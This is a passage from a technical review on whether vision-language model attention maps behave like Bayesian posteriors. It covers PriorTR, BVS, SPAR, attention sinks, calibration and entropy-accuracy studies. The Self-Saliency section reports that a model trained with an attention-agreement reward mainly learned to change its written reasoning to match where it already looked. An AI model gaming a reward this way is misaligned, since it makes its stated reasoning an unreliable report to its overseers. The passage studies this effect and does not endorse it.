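Chen and colleagues object that P mixes the effect of the question with the prior, but a posterior is supposed to combine the two. If P were the correct posterior over which region holds the evidence, keeping the regions with the highest P would be the best way to keep the evidence. In the example, keeping the sky would preserve the evidence with probability 0.50, and keeping the kite would preserve it with probability 0.15. Multiplying P by log(P/Q) would then make the choice worse.

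The correction improved accuracy, so P is probably not that posterior. This inference isn't conclusive, because an answer may need several tokens, and a hundred similar patches of sky may be no more useful than one. But it fits how Chen and colleagues use the word "prior", to mean a bias to remove rather than a reasonable starting belief.

They also write P as the product of Q and P/Q, and call P/Q the "semantic lift" of the question. This is an identity that would hold even if Q came from a different model given a different photograph, so its resemblance to prior times likelihood is not evidence that Q is a prior.

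For P/Q to mean more than this, both maps have to be distributions over the same hidden variable R, before and after the question X. Bayes' rule then gives

P(R)/Q(R) = p(X | R)/p(X)

The denominator p(X) is the same for every region, so the lift is proportional to the likelihood. Dividing the kite's lift by the sky's gives a likelihood ratio of 3.00/0.83 = 3.6. The question "What colour is the kite?" would then be only 3.6 times as probable if the evidence were in the kite region as if it were in the sky, which seems far too low.

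Averaging over tokens could explain the low ratio. Suppose the words "what", "colour", "is" and "the" all have the same attention map as the separator, while "kite" has 0.10 on the sky, 0.55 on the kite, 0.20 on the trees and 0.15 on the grass. The average over the five words is exactly P. Most of P's 0.50 on the sky then comes from the four words that don't indicate where to look, and adding more such words would move P closer to Q. Under the Gaussian model, each word's weights are also a posterior over which key produced that word's own query, so Q and P don't share a hidden variable.

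Variational Information Flow, by contrast, uses a training penalty that pulls its prior towards its answer-aware posterior. Ordinary VLM training has no such penalty to tie the separator's attention to the question's attention.

### A check with two questions

Bayes' rule does make a prediction that could fail. Let X₁ be "What colour is the kite?" and X₂ be "What has a long tail?" Both concern the same region R. Assume they are conditionally independent given R, which means that once R is known, one question makes the other neither more nor less probable. Then

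p(R | X₁, X₂) ∝ p(R) · p(X₁ | R) · p(X₂ | R)

Each likelihood is proportional to that question's posterior divided by the prior, so this becomes

p(R | X₁, X₂) ∝ Q · (P₁/Q) · (P₂/Q) = P₁P₂/Q

A researcher can measure Q, P₁ and P₂ separately, calculate the joint posterior, and compare it with the attention map the model produces when the prompt contains both questions.

| Region | Q | P₁ | P₂ | Bayes' prediction for both | Average of P₁ and P₂ |
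|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.45 |
| Kite | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| Trees | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Grass | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Neither question alone gives the kite more than 0.25, but both together should give it 0.52. Simple averaging would give it only 0.20, so the two predictions are easy to tell apart.

PriorTR's P would fail the check in this example whatever the model did with the second question. Tokens in the first question can't attend to the second, so adding it leaves their attention unchanged. If the questions are equally long and all their tokens give the image the same total attention, the first question contributes half of the average. The sky's share is then at least half of 0.50, or 0.25, but Bayes' rule gives 0.23. A fairer test would use the last token's attention in a later layer, where the model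 could already have combined the two questions.

Chen and colleagues don't report a test like this, and there seems to be no published one for any VLM. The closest result is in *Tinted Frames* (2026), which studied how the form of a question affects attention. Attention within the target area fell from 19% for open-ended questions to around 12% for yes-or-no questions and 13% for multiple choice, and attention to the image became more spread out. Asking for the same information in a different form shouldn't change where the evidence is, so a belief about the region should have stayed about the same.

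### Is the separator's attention a fair prior?

The separator's clear advantage is that it can't attend to the question. The exact choice of token also seems to matter little, with one exception. When Chen and colleagues replaced the newline with a full stop, a comma or the words "Image" and "Look", the MMBench score stayed between 60.6 and 61.2, but it dropped to 54.4 with the token that normally starts a text. That token can't attend to the question either, so this property alone isn't enough to make a good baseline. The researchers attribute the drop to the fact that this token never appeared in the middle of a sequence during training.

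Stable scores don't show that Q is the right prior, though. As with any prior, the posteriors for all the questions people might ask about an image should average to Q. The kite question lowers the sky's weight from 0.60 to 0.50, so other questions must raise it above 0.60. If nearly every question lowered it, 0.60 would be too high. Researchers could test this by asking many questions about each photograph, but Chen and colleagues don't report doing so.

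Position could also distort Q. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that, whatever the image shows, attention rises sharply towards the last image tokens, which represent the bottom of the image. The separator directly follows those tokens and the question comes later, so this bias may affect Q and P differently. The paper estimates the bias by averaging attention over many images. The result is closer to a prior held before seeing the image, whereas Q is specific to one image. Attention sinks are another problem. *See What You Are Told* (2025) found that some image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B draw high attention from text tokens regardless of what the text says. Dividing by Q would remove their effect only if they drew equal attention from the separator and the question.

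Other researchers use a neutral prompt as the baseline. Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025), in *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, divide the attention map for a question by the map for "Write a general description of the image." They don't present this as Bayesian. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026) divides by attention under a query about the whole scene. *Thinking Without Images* (2026) subtracts the map for a general description prompt instead, and *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) subtracts attention scores measured with "N/A" in place of the question.

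These baselines and Q can look very different. *Focusing by Contrastive Attention* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the same general instruction as Zhang and colleagues. The resulting map was close to even, with a KL divergence of 0.147 from a uniform map, compared with 0.812 for the map with a specific question. Chen and colleagues instead found that the separator responds strongly to high-contrast regions and textured backgrounds. The results don't contradict each other, because the two studies use different layers, but they would give a researcher different estimates of the model's prior.

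The studies also differ in how they use the baseline. Under Bayes' rule, dividing the posterior by the prior gives the likelihood up to a constant, but subtracting the prior does not. Ge and colleagues assume that attention is the product of visual noise and a signal from the question, which has the same form as prior times likelihood. They use the corrected map to crop and enlarge parts of the image, and their relative gain on TextVQA was 9.33% with division and 4.53% with subtraction. But in the PriorTR experiments, subtraction did better than the plain log ratio at every budget, scoring 87.6 against 81.7 with 64 tokens. Since each formula works better in one application, neither result is much evidence for or against the baseline being a true prior.

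### Attention as the prior for a search

*BVS* (Bayesian Visual Search; Li and Peng, 2026) is a method for finding small objects in very large images. Its prior is attention that already depends on the question. The unknown is a function that gives every location and zoom level a relevance between 0 and 1. BVS models this function as a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which nearby points tend to have similar values.

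The initial estimate comes from attention rollout, which starts at the last token and works backwards, stopping at the middle layer. BVS rescales the resulting map to between 0 and 1. It then crops a part of the image, asks a VLM to score the crop's relevance, and updates the estimate. For the point it has just examined, the update is

new estimate = old estimate + gain × (score − old estimate)

If attention gives the kite region a relevance of 0.2, the crop scores 0.9 and the gain is 0.8, the new estimate is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.76. The gain is larger when the initial estimate is uncertain and the scores are reliable. Estimates for nearby points also change, but by less. BVS chooses each crop by adding a bonus for uncertainty to the current estimate, so it sometimes selects regions where attention was low. By default, it uses at most five crops, then removes the irrelevant parts of the image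 before the model answers the original question.

With Qwen3-VL-8B, BVS raised accuracy from 82.7% to 93.2% on V* and from 72.8% to 79.5% on HR-Bench 8K. The quality of the prior mattered a lot:

| Source of the prior | Relevant regions covered (%) | Accuracy on V* (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Rollout through all layers | 12.0 | 82.2 |
| Similarity of word and image vectors | 66.4 | 84.8 |
| Last token's attention in one middle layer | 76.5 | 88.5 |
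| Rollout stopped at the middle layer | 92.9 | 93.2 |

The search did slightly worse than no search when it started from the worst prior, so the updates didn't compensate for a bad prior.

Unlike PriorTR, BVS specifies an unknown, a prior and a likelihood, and its estimates follow from Bayes' rule. But this doesn't show that the VLM's attention is a belief. The attention in these experiments came from an older model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, not the model that answered the questions. The relevance map also isn't a distribution over R, because several places can have a relevance near 1 at once. For a question about whether a ball is to the left of a water dispenser, both objects are relevant. The scoring prompt has the VLM ignore words such as "left" and check only whether the named objects are present.

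PriorTR can treat question-dependent attention as a posterior while BVS treats it as a prior, because BVS examines the crops after the model has read the question. In *Bifocal* (2026), such attention takes the place of the likelihood, since the method multiplies each token's attention by a "local-density prior", the fraction of neighbouring tokens that survived an earlier round of pruning.

### Bayes' rule over words

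Some papers apply Bayes' rule to the next word instead of to image regions. Jiao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Semantic Attention from Structural Bias in the Attention Manifold*, write, for the next word y, the image V and the text so far T,

P(y | V, T) ∝ P(y | T) · P(V | y, T)

The prior is the probability the language model gives each word from the text alone, and the likelihood is how well the image supports each word. Suppose the text is "The kite is", and the prior is 0.70 for "red" and 0.30 for "green". If the image is six times as probable when the kite is green as when it is red, the posterior for "green" is (6 × 0.30)/(0.70 + 6 × 0.30) = 0.72. If the model gets no useful information from the image, both words have the same likelihood, and the posterior for "red" is the same as its prior, 0.70. Jiao and colleagues suggest that this is how VLMs come to describe things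 that aren't in the image.

They argue that it happens when attention mostly follows a fixed pattern unrelated to the text. Their proof assumes that the image then supports all candidate words about equally, and uses Bayes' rule to conclude that the posterior approaches the language prior. The derivation is standard, but the assumption needs evidence. In this account, attention weights affect how much image information reaches the prediction, and are neither the prior nor the posterior. *Breaking the Illusion* (Jiang, An and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula and describes attention as a practical proxy for where the visual evidence is. It says that explicitly separating a VLM's internal features into prior and likelihood is intractable.

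Jiao and colleagues' method, SPAR, estimates the fixed pattern separately for each head in the first two layers by averaging attention over all the text tokens. It subtracts at least this average from each token's attention and sets negative results to zero. It subtracts more at image tokens whose internal vectors have high variance, which the researchers associate with attention sinks. SPAR then returns some of the removed attention to the remaining regions, and returns more when the remaining attention is concentrated.

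SPAR raised LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on POPE from 76.7% to 85.2%. In GaslightingBench, a user follows a question with a false claim about the image. With a prompt warning the model about misleading users, accuracy after the false claim was 33.9%, and adding SPAR raised it to 41.7%. Without the step that gives attention back, accuracy was again 33.9%, so subtracting the supposed bias was not enough on its own.

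SPAR and PriorTR interpret nearly the same attention map in opposite ways. PriorTR averages attention over the question's tokens in layer 2 and calls the result a posterior that depends on the question. SPAR averages attention over the text tokens in layers 1 and 2 and calls the result a bias that doesn't depend on the question. Both papers test LLaVA-1.5-7B. Ignoring differences in how they treat separate heads, both would calculate 0.50, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.15 for the four regions in the kite example. SPAR would subtract at least these amounts from the attention of the word "kite", leaving at most 0.40 on the kite region and nothing on the other three.

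## Observation: which image regions receive attention

Human annotations can help decide between the interpretations in PriorTR and SPAR. If people mark the image regions that contain the evidence for each question, researchers can check whether attention falls there. Attention would also have to be calibrated to count as a posterior, but most studies check only whether the marked regions get more attention than the rest.

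### Layers that favour the evidence

Liu and colleagues used VisualCoT, a dataset in which people drew boxes around the part of each image that a question depends on. They counted every patch that overlaps a box as evidence. For each layer, they averaged the heads' attention to the image at the step that produces the first output token and calculated the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence patch receives more attention than a randomly chosen other patch. An uninformative layer scores about 50%.

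The examples used to select the best layers came from TextVQA. The table gives the average AUROC on TextVQA and on three datasets of documents, receipts and infographics that were not used in the selection.

| Model | Selected layers | First half of layers | Second half | Selected layers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14, 15, 17, 19 of 32 | 68.2 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 13 to 16 of 40 | 73.1 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
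| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 18, 22, 24 of 28 | 59.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | seven from 49 to 56 of 64 | 51.3 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 17, 19, 21, 23 of 34 | 56.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | seven from 35 to 58 of 62 | 55.4 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

According to the paper, deep layers find the evidence, but in LLaVA-1.5-13B the four best layers are all in the first half of the network.

A high AUROC is weak evidence that attention weights can be read as probabilities, because AUROC depends only on how the tokens rank. Suppose 10 of an image's 576 tokens cover the evidence and have a weight of 0.002 each, while the other 566 share the remaining 0.98 equally, at about 0.0017 each. The AUROC is 100%, but the evidence's total weight, read as a posterior probability, is only 2%.

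An attention map can also score well without depending on the question. The questions in all four datasets are about written text. Suppose text covers 40% of a receipt, and the model attends about equally to all of the text and not at all to blank paper. An evidence patch then receives more attention than every blank patch and, through small random differences, more than about half of the other text patches. The AUROC is 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80%, close to the scores in the last column. Scoring the same map against the evidence for a different question about the same receipt would show how much of the result depends on the question.

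Liu and colleagues also separated the questions that the models answered correctly from those they got wrong. In both groups, the later layers gave evidence patches much more attention than other patches. The wrong answers included refusals, invented details and partly correct replies. The researchers call this pattern of attending to the evidence but answering wrongly "seeing but not believing", and suggest two causes. The language model may favour familiar word combinations over what the image shows, as when a VLM linked "logitech" with "nano receiver". VLMs may also make poor use of relevant material when irrelevant material surrounds it, as language models do with retrieved documents. Both explanations rest on earlier research rather than a direct test.

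The finding is compatible with the posterior reading, since a correct belief about where the evidence lies doesn't guarantee a correct answer.

If models attend to the evidence more reliably than their answers suggest, highlighting the attended regions might improve those answers. Liu and colleagues smooth the attention map from the selected layers, darken the parts of the image with little attention, and ask the question again with an instruction to rely especially on the highlighted region. Across eight VLMs, the share of answers that exactly matched the reference rose by 5.7 points on average. LLaVA-NeXT-7B gained the most, from 38.5% to 49.6%. But extracting attention from LLaVA-NeXT-7B and both InternVL models took too much memory, so their highlighting came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The four Qwen and Gemma models gained 4.6 to 6.5 points.

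Some of the gain may come from the new prompt, which also told the models to use only words from the picture. A general instruction to focus on the relevant evidence changed scores by less than one point, but it didn't include that restriction.

### Heads that find a described object

Averaging over heads hides large differences between them. Kang and colleagues searched for individual heads that locate objects, with a selection rule that needs no bounding boxes. They took 1,000 examples from RefCOCO, where each description refers to one object in a photograph, and recorded every head's attention from the last text token. They excluded the first two layers and any head whose total attention to the image was too low (below 24% on average in LLaVA-1.5-7B).

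For each remaining head, they marked the patches with above-average attention and grouped the marked patches that touch. If pᵢ is the share of marked patches in group i, the spatial entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. It is zero for a single group and, with natural logarithms, 1.39 for four equal groups. They listed the ten heads with the lowest spatial entropy in each example, then ranked the heads by how often each was listed.

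They compared the maps with the true outlines of the objects only afterwards. The maps from higher-ranked heads overlapped more with the objects, with a rank correlation above 0.7 in every model. The top two heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B were both in layer 14, in the same part of the network as the layers that Liu and colleagues selected using boxes.

To locate an object, the researchers smooth the maps of the top three heads, add them up, and keep the strongest patches. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, this found 86.5% of the objects in RefCOCO's validation set. Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to output boxes, found 87.0%, while the best earlier method that needed no such training found 65.0%. Scores for the ten VLMs in the study ranged from 73.2% to 87.2%. Different descriptions can refer to different objects in the same photograph, so maps that did not depend on the text could not have scored this well.

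These results are impressive for location, but they don't test whether the weights behave as probabilities, because the method uses only which patches get the most attention. The selection also favoured concentrated maps, so the low entropy of these heads isn't evidence that the model is certain. Every RefCOCO description has exactly one right object, so the test doesn't penalise a head that always concentrates somewhere. A posterior would have to spread across the candidates if someone asked for "the car" in a street with three similar cars.

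Gandikota and Bau (2026) looked for heads whose attention moves with the question in *Gaze Heads*. They gave Qwen3-VL-8B strips of six comic panels and asked what was happening in each panel in turn. A head's score is the attention from the last prompt token to the panel in question, averaged over the six questions and 500 strips. They did not rescale this attention over the image, because a head that puts almost no attention on the image can still produce a map that looks perfect after rescaling.

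Of the 1,152 heads, the 100 highest-scoring were mostly in layers 20 to 28. When the model described the whole strip, these heads' attention moved from panel to panel with the story, switching within a few tokens. The paper's examples of low-scoring heads had diffuse attention that stayed the same whichever panel the question named.

### What selecting heads can show

Researchers can use human-drawn boxes to select layers or heads whose attention falls on the relevant evidence. If the attention of those layers or heads also falls on the evidence in new images, it contains real information about location. But this doesn't show that attention in general can be read as a belief, because the researchers counted only the parts of the model they had selected with the boxes.

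Most attention heads may have nothing to do with location, and the selected heads may point to the right place with weights that are wrong as probabilities. Similarly, an engineer who searches a thousand factory gauges for the three that best follow the outdoor temperature may well find three good ones, but the other gauges still wouldn't be thermometers, and even the chosen three might not read in degrees.

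Which heads rank highest depends heavily on the criterion. Gandikota and Bau ranked the heads of one model by their own score, by Kang and colleagues' criterion, and by unusually high attention to image tokens compared with other heads in the same layer. The three top-ten lists had almost no heads in common, and only 13 heads were in all three top-100 lists.

The gaze heads also seem to have a narrow function. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026) identifies groups of heads that handle different steps of a task. Of the 32 heads it assigns to reading the next region, 23 are among the top 100 gaze heads, compared with only 7 of the 50 heads it assigns to other steps. Anyone who calls attention a belief about location therefore has to specify which heads they mean, preferably choosing them for a reason other than their agreement with the boxes.

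### Patches that draw attention without holding evidence

Attention sinks can dominate heatmaps that average over many heads. *See What You Are Told* identifies sinks from their internal vectors. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, it classifies a token as a sink if component 1,415 or 2,533 of the token's vector is at least 20 times the root-mean-square size of all the components. The token that starts a text, a familiar sink in language models, also has large values in these two components, which suggests that image sinks come from a mechanism in the underlying language model. Image sinks mostly lie in the background of the image.

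Performance hardly changed when the researchers stopped text tokens from reading the image sinks, but it dropped considerably when they blocked the same number of randomly chosen image tokens. After multiplication by their attention weights, the vectors from the sinks were also much smaller than those from other image tokens. The large weights on sinks therefore have little effect on the output.

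Tang and Shin (2026), in *Hawkeye*, measured how much attention goes to sinks in newer models. Hawkeye is a version of Qwen3-VL with additional training in reading blurred text. They compared it with the original 4B and 8B models on 160 video frames. For each generated token, they averaged attention to the image over all heads in the last four layers. They defined a sink as a patch whose average attention is more than 50 times that of the median patch.

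Two or three patches without useful content, called sinks, received 41% of the original 4B model's attention to the image and 32% of the 8B model's, although a typical frame had about 940 image tokens. In the median frame, a sink was the most attended patch for 98–100% of generated tokens. If this attention were a posterior, it would mean that nearly every word on a label most probably came from the same empty patch.

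Tang and Shin examined 91 images from smart glasses, looking at words that the model wrote and that text-recognition software also found in the image. With the sinks excluded, the most attended patch at the step that produced such a word lay on that word in the image 41% of the time in the original 4B model and 34% of the time in the 8B model, compared with about 2% expected by chance.

These results are consistent with the AUROC scores, because AUROC depends only on how the patches are ranked. In an image with 566 non-evidence patches, one sink can lower the AUROC by at most 0.2 points, even if it takes 40% of the attention, which would make the attention badly wrong as a posterior.

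A defender of the posterior reading could treat the sink as an extra option, "none of these regions", and rescale the other weights. The Gaussian model allows this, just as it allows rescaling over the image alone. But researchers then need a separate rule for identifying sinks, and their conclusions can depend on that rule. For example, an early version of Hawkeye seemed to spread its attention more widely than the original model, but only when the sinks were included.

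Some sinks may also be useful. In *To Sink or Not to Sink*, Luo and colleagues (2026) improved several VLMs on mathematical, logical and geometric questions by explicitly using sinks that arise in the vision encoder. If these tokens summarise large parts of the image, attending to them makes sense, but the attention weight on such a token still isn't a belief about the patch at its position.

### Attention near the border

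Averaging the maps over many questions gives a simple test of calibration. If each map is a correct posterior, the average weight on a region should equal how often that region holds the evidence. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* provides the numbers for this test, though it doesn't present them that way. The study used 1,800 questions from VisualCoT and averaged attention over all layers, heads and generated tokens. It divided each region's share of the attention by its share of the patches, so a value of 1 means that the region receives attention in proportion to its size. The last row gives the same measure for the boxes that people drew.

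| Source | Border patches | All other patches | Highest single patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1.20 | 0.92 | 6.64, top left |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 1.18 | 0.95 | 2.29, bottom left |
| GLM-4.1V-Thinking | 1.50 | 0.82 | 7.79, top right |
| Nemotron-Omni | 1.43 | 0.87 | 3.86, top right |
| Human boxes | 0.53 | 1.14 | 1.87, away from the border |

The models put 2.2 to 2.8 times as much attention on the border as the human boxes justify. The comparison isn't exact, because large boxes count for more than small ones, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The average attention map is therefore poorly calibrated. Selected heads might be better calibrated, especially with their attention sinks removed, but they would need the same test.

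### The same question in another form

*Tinted Frames* tested whether the form of a question changes how much attention Qwen2.5-VL-7B gives to the target area of an image. It used 10,000 questions from GQA, each in an open-ended, a yes-or-no and a multiple-choice form, and measured attention with attention rollout, starting from the output tokens. Changing a question like "What colour is the chair?" to "Is the chair brown?" lowered the share of attention inside the target area from 19% to about 12%. On V*, which has smaller targets, this share fell by about half.

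The early layers behaved similarly for all three forms, and the difference appeared around layers 12 to 22. Rewording the question had about three times as much effect as changing the instruction about how to answer. Part of the fall may reflect the image receiving less attention in total, which rescaling would hide. But the entropy of the attention also rose and more of it went to sinks, so its distribution within the image changed too.

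A location belief can legitimately change with the form of a question, for example because the required evidence may change. The paper illustrates a change of form with "How many dogs are there?" and "Is there a dog?", but the first question requires finding every dog and the second only one. The GQA questions were meant to avoid such differences, though rewriting 10,000 of them with a language model probably left some.

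Another reason is that "Is the chair brown?" contains an extra clue. If there are two chairs and only one is brown, the posterior should move towards the brown one. But extra evidence makes a calibrated posterior more concentrated on average, and the attention became more spread out.

The choice of output token could explain more of the difference. An open-ended answer might contain the word "brown", which the model has to get from the chair, while the other answer might just be "yes". Wang and colleagues found that attention is better placed at words that state a visual fact than at a final answer. *Where VLMs Look, and What They Miss* (2026), a Princeton thesis on Qwen3-VL, found that the reasoning versions of the model attend to the image mainly while they write their reasoning. Comparing the question forms at a token before the answer would help separate a change in belief from a change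 in what the model is writing.

For now, the format effect is better explained if attention measures how much information the model takes from each region for its current output. A person who knows exactly where the chair is might look at it only briefly before saying "yes". The thesis also supports this interpretation. Its reasoning versions attended more to the image than the standard versions did, but less precisely to the relevant objects. If attention were a belief about location, the reasoning versions would have vaguer beliefs about where things are, even though they are generally more accurate.

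### Training attention to follow the reasoning

A model's attention can also be judged against its written reasoning. If the model writes that the sign above the door is blue, one would expect its attention to be on the sign. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* introduces Self-Saliency, which trains Qwen3-VL-8B to increase the agreement between its attention and its reasoning. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs more probable if they earn a high reward.

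For each reasoning step that describes the image, a separate object detector finds the regions that the text mentions. The researchers then average the attention of heads 28 and 31 in layer 22 over the words of that step. They chose these two heads because agreement with marked regions in them correlated most strongly with correct answers. The attention reward is

average attention inside the mentioned region / highest attention anywhere in the image

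and the model also earns rewards for correct answers and proper formatting.

This reward doesn't require attention to be a posterior. If the reasoning mentions the car in the four-region example, weights of 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10 earn 0.76/0.76 = 1. Equal weights of 0.25 also earn 1, although they don't distinguish the car from the other regions.

Self-Saliency averaged 64.3 over 25 benchmarks, compared with 63.5 for the same training without the attention reward. The average was 63.3 when the regions came from the question instead of the reasoning, and 63.4 with a fixed rectangle in the centre. The small improvement therefore seems to depend on using the regions that the reasoning mentions. That makes it more convincing than the gains of HINT and SCR, the older methods that also seemed to work with random importance scores. However, the score on HallusionBench fell from 63.2 for the original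 model to 55.7 with Self-Saliency, and most of that fall also occurred without the attention reward.

The agreement could have improved because attention moved towards the objects in the text or because the text changed to mention places that already had attention. To find out which, the researchers ran the models from before and after this training on the same 200 pieces of reasoning. In the two rewarded heads, the share of attention inside the mentioned regions stayed at 46.2%. Averaged over all the heads in layer 22, it rose only from 61.2% to 62.1%. The reasoning changed much more, becoming about a third shorter and referring to larger regions. The model had mainly learned to write about places that already had its attention.

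## Correlation: whether focused attention goes with correct answers

If attention weights are beliefs about where the evidence lies, widely spread (high-entropy) weights should mean that the model is unsure. Zhu and Feng already interpreted a fall in entropy as greater certainty, and the Lavender paper treated low entropy as a sign of better attention. One test of this interpretation is whether VLMs answer more accurately when their attention is concentrated.

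### What calibration would require

If people have marked which image regions contain the evidence, researchers can test calibration directly by checking whether regions with a weight of 0.76 contain it about 76% of the time and regions with a weight of 0.25 about 25% of the time.

Calibration also constrains entropy. Over many calibrated maps, the average negative base-2 logarithm of the weight on the region that holds the evidence equals the average entropy, which is 1.15 bits for maps with weights like 0.04, 0.10, 0.76 and 0.10. If the average negative logarithm is higher than the average entropy, the maps are overconfident.

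Most studies measure whether the model's answer was right, which is easier. Accuracy is only indirect evidence about calibration, because a model can find the right region and misread it, or miss the region and guess correctly. Suppose a model answers 90% of questions correctly when it relies on the right region and 60% when it relies on a wrong one. Half of its attention maps are focused, and their top region is right 76% of the time. The other half spread attention evenly, so the region it relies on is right 25% of the time. Accuracy is then 83% with focused maps and 68% with even ones.

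Because relying on the right region raises accuracy by 30 points, a 51-point difference in finding the evidence produces only a 15-point difference in accuracy. The correlation between entropy and correct answers is then only about −0.18, even though the maps are perfectly calibrated. If relying on the right region raised accuracy by 10 points instead, the correlation would be about −0.06. So if attention is a posterior, the correlation should be negative, but it may be weak.

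### Almost no correlation in 3,090 cases

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether the shape of an attention map predicts a correct answer in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. For each layer, they averaged attention to the image over all heads and answer tokens, rescaled it to sum to one and calculated its entropy. They also kept the patches that make up the top 30% of the attention, grouped those that share a side, and counted the groups beyond the first, so a map with a single focus has a count of zero.

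The 3,090 cases consisted of 1,000 POPE questions about whether an object is present, 1,000 counting questions, 1,000 questions about spatial relations and 90 open-ended questions. The correlation with correctness was −0.012 for entropy (95% confidence interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 for the cluster count (−0.034 to 0.036). When the researchers sampled ten answers to each question, agreement among the answers had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness, so the test could detect other signals. *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports the same correlations from the same cases, so the two papers count as one study.

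The next table compares several signals on POPE. The scores are AUROCs for telling correct answers from wrong ones, so 0.5 is chance.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5 | PaliGemma | Qwen2-VL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Network trained on the full attention maps | 0.725 | not reported | not reported |
| Probe of the hidden state, best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |
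| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |

The probe is a small classifier that uses the hidden state (a layer's vector in the residual stream) to predict whether the answer is correct. In LLaVA, it did far better than any measure based on attention, but in PaliGemma it scored only 0.738.

The attention network's score of 0.725 shows that LLaVA's maps contain some information about correctness, and more than the probability LLaVA gives its own answer. The network received the weights of all 576 patches in all 32 layers, so it could use location, which entropy ignores. But it might have learned something other than a belief about location. For example, if the network can tell from the maps that LLaVA is about to say "yes", and LLaVA is wrong more often when it says "yes", the network could use that to predict correctness.

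### Would a good posterior have passed?

The result is strong evidence against trusting an answer because its heatmap is sharp. It's weaker evidence against the posterior reading, because many of the 3,090 questions can't be answered from a single region. A counting question, for example, may require several. In one of the study's examples, LLaVA's attention formed three clusters in a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92. The three clusters were appropriate for that picture and didn't indicate doubt.

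POPE has the opposite problem, since many of its questions are about objects that aren't in the picture. To answer "no" correctly, a model arguably has to consider the whole image, so a sensible belief would be focused when the object is present and spread out when it is absent. Both could lead to correct answers.

Mann and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their result. Attention was tightly focused on the relevant object in about 15% of the LLaVA failures they examined, and it was scattered in about 22% of correct answers, mostly for questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day is rainy. Those percentages alone don't produce a correlation of zero, because the correlation also depends on how many correct answers had focused attention.

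Mixing types of question can hide a relationship between focused attention and correct answers. Suppose that for questions about objects, 80 of 100 answers with focused attention maps are right, compared with 60 of 100 with diffuse maps. Add 100 easy questions about the whole scene, all with diffuse maps and right answers. Accuracy is now 80% for both kinds of map, so the correlation disappears. Mixing can't be the full explanation, since entropy also failed to predict correct answers on POPE alone, where every question has the same form.

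How the study measured entropy may also be responsible. Averages over all heads include attention sinks, which received 41% of the attention to the image in Qwen3-VL-4B. An even map over 576 patches has an entropy of 9.2 bits. If one sink receives 40% of the attention and the rest stays even, the entropy drops to 6.5 bits, the same as for an even map over about 89 patches. Differences in entropy between images could therefore mostly reflect sinks.

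Mann and colleagues also tried selecting the heads with the largest direct effect on the output. The best combination of attention features then explained at most 0.8% of the variation in correctness in LLaVA and Qwen2-VL, but 8% in PaliGemma. The 8% figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, which isn't negligible, although picking the best of several combinations probably inflates it. The researchers didn't test the few heads known to locate objects. They studied only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and warn that larger models or other designs may behave differently.

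Attention did matter for the answers. When the researchers masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA and 11.3 in PaliGemma. They conclude that attention helps the model extract features but doesn't encode how uncertain those features are. The masking result supports the first half, though they don't report the drop from masking a random 30% of patches, which would also have lowered accuracy somewhat. An attention map can pick out useful patches even when its entropy doesn't predict errors.

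### A study that found a relationship

Ge and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about entropy. They measured the entropy of attention to the image at the last generated token and averaged it over a range of layers. As this average rose from 5.1 to 6.8, accuracy fell from about 76% to 65%, which they call a strong negative correlation.

The relationship is strong for group averages but weak for individual answers. If entropy were evenly distributed over that range and accuracy fell linearly as entropy rose, the correlation for individual answers would be about −0.07. Even if half of the answers were at each extreme, it would be only −0.12. Both values are stronger than any in Mann and colleagues' interval, which ends at −0.047, but the two studies' results differ much less than their conclusions suggest. A user who trusted only the lowest-entropy answers in Ge and colleagues' study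 would still get a wrong answer about a quarter of the time.

The cause of the relationship is also unclear. Ge and colleagues found that attention entropy rose with texture, measured as the share of pixels that lie on an edge, and with colour complexity, measured as the entropy of the hues in the image. A shelf of colourful bottles might make a model uncertain which bottle the question refers to, in which case entropy would track real uncertainty about location. But clutter might also spread attention and make labels harder to read without any such uncertainty.

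Researchers could separate these explanations by keeping the image fixed and changing only the ambiguity of the question. For an image of a street with three cars, one of them red, "Where is the car?" has three possible answers, while "Where is the red car?" has one. If entropy reflects uncertainty about location, it should be higher for the first question even though the clutter is identical.

### Where the attention falls

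Entropy doesn't measure where attention falls, so its near-zero correlation with correctness leaves open whether location matters. Xi, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Large Vision–Language Models Get Lost in Attention*, compared 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers to POPE questions. They linked two image patches whenever the attention weight from one to the other, averaged over heads, was at least 0.1. The share of links with at least one end in the box around the object in the question averaged 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones.

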